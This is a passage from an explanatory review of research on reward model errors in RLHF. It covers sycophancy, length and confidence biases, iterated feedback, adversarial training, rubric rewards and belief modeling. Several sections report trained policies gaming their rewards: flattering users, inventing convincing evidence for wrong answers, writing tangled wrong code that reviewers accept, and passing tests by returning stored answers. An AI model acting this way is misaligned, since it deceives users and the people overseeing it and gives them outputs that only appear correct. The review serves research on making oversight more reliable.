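In the first two rows, a harmful bias falls by almost half as the model grows thirteenfold. The larger model also agrees more often when the user is right, so it is better at distinguishing when the user is right from when the user is wrong. This is the pattern expected when approximation error shrinks. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the smaller model was tested only on questions it could answer, which were probably easier.

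If another thirteenfold increase in size lowered the error rate by the same number of percentage points, a model of about 107 billion parameters would favor the wrong answer 4% of the time. If it lowered the rate by the same proportion, the rate would be 13%. Results from only two sizes aren't enough to tell which is more likely, or whether the decline would stop at some level set by the labels.

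The reward models in the last two rows both have 8 billion parameters and come from the same family of language models, yet one favors the user's mistake almost twice as often. The 27-point gap between them is wider than the 19-point gap between the two sizes of Qwen3 model, so differences in training data and method can matter more than a large difference in size.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove sycophancy from reward models after training. They computed the average difference in a network's internal activity between answers with and without a bias, then subtracted the part of each answer's activity that lay in the direction of that difference. For sycophancy, this reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. The networks seem to represent agreement with the user together with information they need.

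### Length, jargon and confidence

Reward models can err in either direction on length. On school mathematics problems, an older reward model tested by Fein and colleagues could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. When the researchers padded the correct solutions from about 170 words to 480, the model usually scored them above the incorrect ones. Several newer reward models penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a shorter, incorrect solution higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

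So the old flaw disappeared from better models, but deliberate changes to the data helped remove it and also created a new one. The earlier finding that reward models trained on more forum votes rely less on length supports the overfitting view more directly.

All five reward models also favored confident wording. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged this way, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Subtracting the corresponding direction from the network's activations reduced this bias and, in a separate test, the length bias, without changing overall accuracy much. The edited models were no larger, so lack of capacity can't have been the main cause of these biases.

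To find out whether such preferences come from people, researchers need to compare reward models with people on the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same data.

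On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. The exaggerated features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models' choices. In a sample of the training data, an answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without. The reward models turned this slight advantage into a strong preference that people did not share when jargon was the main difference between the answers.

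Here the reward models mispredict their labelers' judgments. This is closest to estimation error, but more comparisons of the usual kind might not remove it, because jargon and quality would still occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. This result supports the overfitting view if "more data" includes data designed to separate quality from the features that accompany it.

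For flattery, by contrast, the added data raised the reward models' disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already favored flattering answers less often than people did, and the training widened that gap by making them favor such answers even less. A developer who judged success by agreement with labelers would have rejected this change, even though it was meant to reduce sycophancy and the labelers' own preferences were part of the problem.

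### Removing one bias at a time

A developer who finds a bias can subtract it from the reward, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that optimization may then exploit another bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1. In some runs they deducted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

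The penalty shortened answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens without a penalty to 170 with the largest one. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less well whether it was right. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

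Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already score answers higher without it. The measured rise in confidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shortening the answers may have lowered accuracy in other ways. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, and neither did the policy's tendency to give in to users.

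Removing one bias from a reward can increase another, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose a reward adds quality and two biases, length and confidence, with equal weight, and all three follow independent bell curves. At a KL distance of 4.5 nats, the best policy moves 3 standard deviations along the equally weighted combination of the three, so each rises by 3/√3, or 1.73 standard deviations. If the developer removes length from the reward and optimizes to the same KL distance, quality and confidence each rise by 3/√2, or 2.12.

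Tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the starting policy. After optimization, the correction succeeds without adding a bias in one case and succeeds but adds a new bias in another. In the third, it replaces one bias with another without improving true reward, and in the fourth it makes true reward worse. The proof holds even if the test includes the true reward of every test answer, because those answers needn't resemble the ones the policy will produce.

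The solution is to optimize a policy against the corrected reward model and measure the quality of its outputs along with several other features. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had all the evidence needed to confirm a clean success. Five lowered true reward in at least one setting, including two that the researchers retested.

The length penalty is misspecified. Its developers want concise answers when nothing useful is lost, but the formula subtracts reward for every token, including those that express justified doubt. More comparisons could correct the reward model's bias against hedging, but they wouldn't change the formula.

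### Policies that persuade their judges

A more worrying possibility is that optimization makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In the best-known experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

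Training made people approve of more outputs but hardly improved correctness. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, approval of answers to the reading questions rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice.

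Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded, and the policy could improve its score only by sounding more plausible.

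They repeated the experiment with a newer model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy reward also rose. When they kept the new model and prompt but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the change of model or prompt was enough to stop the decline.

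Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three original settings and did not repeat the study with people, so they haven't shown that persuasion never emerges. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, because busy raters don't read everything either. On that interpretation, the original experiment illustrates misspecification caused by hiding information from the judge, as in the restaurant booking that displaced another diner, so it is poor evidence about reward models that have the information they need. The corrected version supports optimism, but the improvement came from better information, without any added comparisons.

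### Checkers written in advance

Some rewards involve no human preferences, such as rewarding a program for passing unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The developer writes this proxy directly, so it has no estimation or approximation error in the sense used for reward models, and collecting more preference data would not change it. If a bad program passes, it is because the tests are misspecified.

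Wen and colleagues used such a checker in the programming half of their experiment. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. During training, the reward required only the two easiest, because the researchers had noticed that people checking programs usually try a couple of simple cases. The reward agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as people agreed with each other (0.63).

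After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, though the policy had never seen those tests. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made their mistakes harder to spot by reading.

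The critique applies here too, though less strongly. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Even without these faults, a reward based on two easy tests would be a poor measure of correctness.

There is a good argument for calling this overfitting after all. Tests are a sample of the inputs a program will have to handle, and a program that passes two tests and fails the other 32 has fitted the sample without learning the task. On this view, adding tests is adding data. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time, 34 tests 17% of the time, and 90 tests less than 1% of the time.

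This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the choice of tests. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers passes 90 tests as easily as two if it has access to all of them. New tests hidden from the policy would catch that program, but they wouldn't catch one that is insecure or impossible to maintain unless someone also wrote tests for those qualities.

Whether a more capable policy games its tests more or less depends on how often it can solve the problem and how often it can fake a solution. Suppose that, on a hard problem, one attempt in 1,000 is a real solution and one in 100 passes by returning stored answers. Ten of every 11 passing programs are then fakes, and training reinforces them. If a better model solves the problem in one attempt out of five and fakes it as often as before, only about one passing program in 21 is a fake. But the old ratio returns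 when developers give the model problems it can rarely solve, and the share of fakes is higher still if the model has also become better at finding the stored answers.

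## Fresh and better labels compared with more of the same

Defenders of the overfitting view have a good reply to much of this evidence: developers should label the outputs that optimization produces instead of adding more comparisons of the old kind. Fresh labels could make the third premise, about errors where the optimizer searches, hold. The fourth premise is about what the labels reward, so defending it requires better labels, and every way of improving labels introduces a new proxy.

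### Repeated rounds of feedback

The usual way to get fresh labels is to repeat the whole RLHF procedure:

1. Labelers compare pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. The developer adds the new comparisons to the old ones and trains a new reward model on all of them.
3. The developer optimizes a policy against the new reward model, starting from either the original policy or the latest one.
4. The optimized policy writes the next set of answers, and the cycle starts again.

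If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, optimization produces more of it, labelers see and reject it, and the next reward model scores it lower. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, worked this way and retrained its reward model 19 times during a run. Fresh labels were important for summarization but not for simpler tasks that only changed the style of a text.

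Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. One round of optimization gives a gold reward of d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Suppose a developer splits the same d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

There are k rounds, so the factor 1/k cancels. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total is

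d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the optimization into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, as in an earlier example, a single round peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold reward of 1.4. Four rounds over the same distance would give a gold reward of 3.2, and the peak would move to 118 nats, with a gold reward of 5.4.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. It also can't hold for many rounds. In this example, seven rounds over 7.4 nats would exceed the limit that Aouad and colleagues prove for rewards that follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when each round becomes too short, but they don't know how short that is.

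Gao and colleagues assume that the α term is the same for any number of rounds. From this they conclude that repeated feedback doesn't reduce the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection favors outputs whose scores are too high by chance. But labels that accumulate over the rounds should also reduce estimation error on ordinary outputs, which could raise α. Neither coefficient includes systematic label error, because the gold-model design leaves it out.

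*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, and in each round a gold model labeled answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, optimizing beyond about 200 nats pushed the gold reward below zero. By the fourth, the gold reward stayed positive at those distances.

To separate the effect of fresh labels from that of additional ones, one version of the experiment trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons. The fourth reward model therefore had no more data than the first, yet the gold reward still didn't collapse. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, so both freshness and quantity helped. But the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

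The best results came from restarting each round from the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from earlier overoptimization, and on average their gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. But a policy that restarts has to cover the whole distance again, so its distances don't add up in the way Gao and colleagues assumed for the formula. The experiment therefore confirms that repeated rounds help, but not the predicted size of the gain.

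### Choosing what to label

Labels are more useful when the reward model can't already predict them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predicted the labeler's choice for every pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. For example, if the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is more informative than one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which reveals almost nothing.

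This method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional run that used 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons with this method would match a billion conventional ones. This projection is much less certain than the tenfold gain because it extends the conventional curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

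A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and also evaluated the final policies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fresh, well-chosen labels reduce estimation error. If that reward model had rewarded flattery, the policy would probably have learned to flatter with a tenth of the data.

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods got worse after a certain amount of training, even with constantly updated labels. They fixed this without changing the labels, by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Some of what looks like overoptimization may therefore come from the training algorithm.

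A more aggressive approach is to search for the reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. They attacked three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the highly scored answer was worse than an ordinary one in 100% of cases for the model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for the one with 70 billion and 79% for the one with 340 billion. The largest model gave high scores to answers with no punctuation, so size alone had not removed even crude errors.

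Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, each as the loser against an ordinary answer. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. Their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected the extra robustness.

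Quality fell when the researchers added many more than 1,000 of these pairs, probably because the pairs were too similar. Nobody checks the new training pairs, so the method relies on another proxy. It assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. This worked for the adversarial answers, where disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward, but among ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05. As with ensembles, the method misses answers that both reward models overrate.

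*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adversarial training. Policies stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers.

Developers also have to decide whether to label good answers or bad ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for labeling the best ones. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model ranks answers correctly except that it reverses the order within either the better or the worse half. Either way, it gets 75% of random pairs right, and by their formula, optimizing with β = 0.05 moves the policy 2 nats. Average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.95 if the errors are in the worse half, but only to 0.55 if they are in the better half.

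The theory assumes that a score depends only on an answer's true quality, so it doesn't cover bad answers that score well for unrelated reasons, like the garbled Reddit summaries. Developers need labels on those answers too.

### Experts, tools and AI assistance

The experiments with simulated labelers take for granted that whoever labels the new outputs judges them correctly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, list five bottlenecks in human supervision:

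- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification limited by expertise

Hiring more labelers of the same kind mainly speeds up labeling. Choosing informative pairs makes better use of labelers' attention. The other bottlenecks affect which labels people give, so Voudouris and colleagues call for research from the cognitive and social sciences on making human judgments more reliable.

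Expert labelers should reduce systematic label error where ordinary labelers lack knowledge. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had trouble with the hardest misconceptions, which suggests that knowledge matters, but the experiment didn't test whether a policy trained on experts' labels degrades less under optimization.

Adding a few expert labels to a large pool of ordinary ones may achieve little. Suppose that in a certain kind of comparison, ordinary labelers pick the better answer 30% of the time and experts pick it 90% of the time. If the reward model treats all labels equally, experts must supply more than a third of them before the better answer gets the higher score. A developer with 100,000 ordinary labels would need more than 50,000 expert ones, and each additional ordinary label would raise that number. Giving expert labels more weight, or training on them alone, would cost less.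 The reward model would then predict experts' approval, which is also a proxy, and experts in the same profession can make the same mistakes.

Tools can help labelers who aren't experts. In the Skywork experiments, search engines and AI assistants were part of the procedure that improved the reward model most. A lack of information can matter as much as a lack of skill. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the study of misleading policies, restoring the full passages produced most of the gain in accuracy.

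AI assistance could help further as outputs become too complex for people to compare on their own. Asghari and colleagues suggest that a person might check an AI system's explanation of why one answer is better, or judge a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers. The new proxy is how convincing the assistance is, so a policy or an assistant could learn to be convincing without being right.

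*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is skeptical about such help on tasks that are hard to supervise, where human approval doesn't indicate correctness. It warns that debate and recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate more capable systems, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if five assistants are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single assistant.

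### Written rubrics

Rubrics, or lists of criteria, can also supply the reward in training, with a weight for each criterion. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer identifies the condition as an emergency. A language model called the verifier checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Rubrics should reduce errors from learned shortcuts, since length and formatting don't count toward a criterion about emergencies.

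In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rubrics improved when a language model refined them by comparing excellent answers with one another. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones. In finance, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which model's answers won, so the results provide little evidence about whether it judges as people would.

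Rubric scores can also rise while quality falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a policy on medical questions unlike those it had trained on. The policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of such failures, a verifier that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak or a strong verifier and used three frontier models as reference judges.

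The stronger verifier made far fewer errors in applying the rubric. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions with the weak verifier, all three reference judges rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end of training. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the errors involved answers that supplied only some parts of a multi-part criterion.

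The strong verifier didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The reference judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% when they compared answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

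Mahmoud and colleagues found a plausible reason in the rubrics. About 90% of the weight was for containing something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Even HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria physicians wrote, puts 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. The policy's HealthBench score kept rising in the run where judges without a rubric came to prefer the starting policy. These judges are also language models, and the researchers ran each setting only once, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

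The rubric is therefore a new proxy, and a better verifier only measures it more accurately. Rubrics can also carry over errors from the old labels. When Liu and colleagues built CDRRM, the rubric-writing system described earlier, they kept a rubric for training only if a judge using it picked the answer marked as better in the original label. If labelers had preferred a flattering answer, this filter would tend to discard a rubric that penalized flattery.

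Developers can revise rubrics during training, which resembles collecting fresh labels. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that changes criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. This can fix a badly worded criterion, but a requirement that nobody had in mind at the start would have to come from somewhere else.

### Modeling what the labeler believes

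In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose keeping people's feedback as it is but interpreting it according to what they believe the AI did. Suppose a person approves of the robotic hand that only appears to grasp a ball. If the developer knows the person believes the hand has grasped it, the approval should count in favor of grasping the ball, not holding a hand in front of it.

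In their model, every behavior has features, and a person assigns a value to each feature. The person's rating is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present, while the behavior's true worth is the sum for the features actually present. A developer who knows both sets of features can work out the values from the ratings, then use them to calculate the behavior's true worth.

In the restaurant booking described earlier, for example, let r be the value of a reservation for the user and x the value of taking another diner's table. Users who see only the reservation give the hacked booking a rating of 1. An ordinary reward model learns that the hack is worth 1, while the belief model infers only that r = 1. More ratings of the same kind leave x unknown, because none of these users believe anyone has lost a table.

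Now suppose the developer shows users a booking that openly takes someone's table, and they rate it −4. Then r + x = −4, so x = −5. The hidden hack has both features, so it is worth −4, even though everyone who saw only the reservation rated it 1. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the worth of every behavior if people's beliefs about what they see cover, in a precise linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

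This would reduce systematic label error from mistaken beliefs about what the AI system did. The model of those beliefs becomes the new proxy. If the developer wrongly assumes that users noticed the lost table, a rating of 1 implies r + x = 1, and the system would infer that x is zero, meaning that users don't mind taking other people's tables.

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a more flexible belief model can sometimes replace the true one. The replacement must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and still leave no ambiguity about the values. They suggest building it from the internal features of large pretrained models. The proposal is entirely theoretical so far and assumes developers can obtain complete numerical ratings.

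### Stopping earlier

Stopping optimization earlier leaves the reward model's errors in place but limits how far a policy can exploit them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty.

It is hard to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its context, then measure how much less likely the policy is to produce the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without having it in context. In all four main runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' rubric score.

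The signal tracks how well the policy satisfies the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the signal kept improving until the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the starting policy.

The table lists how each remedy affects the three kinds of error. "Shown" means an experiment or a proof supports the entry, often only for small models or simulated labelers. "Conjectured" means the entry rests on an argument that still needs testing.

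| Remedy | Estimation error | Approximation error | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Shown to reduce it, with diminishing returns | No reduction, by definition | Shown not to remove it when the typical label is wrong |
| Larger reward model | Conjectured to reduce it through better pretraining | Shown to reduce it | Shown not to remove it when the typical label is wrong |
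| Fresh labels on the policy's outputs | Shown to reduce it where the optimizer searches | Conjectured to make it matter less, because the model can specialize in current outputs | Conjectured to leave it in place if labelers judge new outputs by the same mistaken standard |
| Better labels | Shown to reduce the number of labels needed for a given accuracy | Conjectured to reduce it if explicit criteria make the pattern simpler | Shown to help when judges gain missing information; conjectured for experts, debate and belief models |
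| Stopping earlier | Shown to limit the harm without reducing the error | Shown to limit the harm without reducing the error | Shown to limit the harm in small simulations where the size of the gap is known; conjectured elsewhere |
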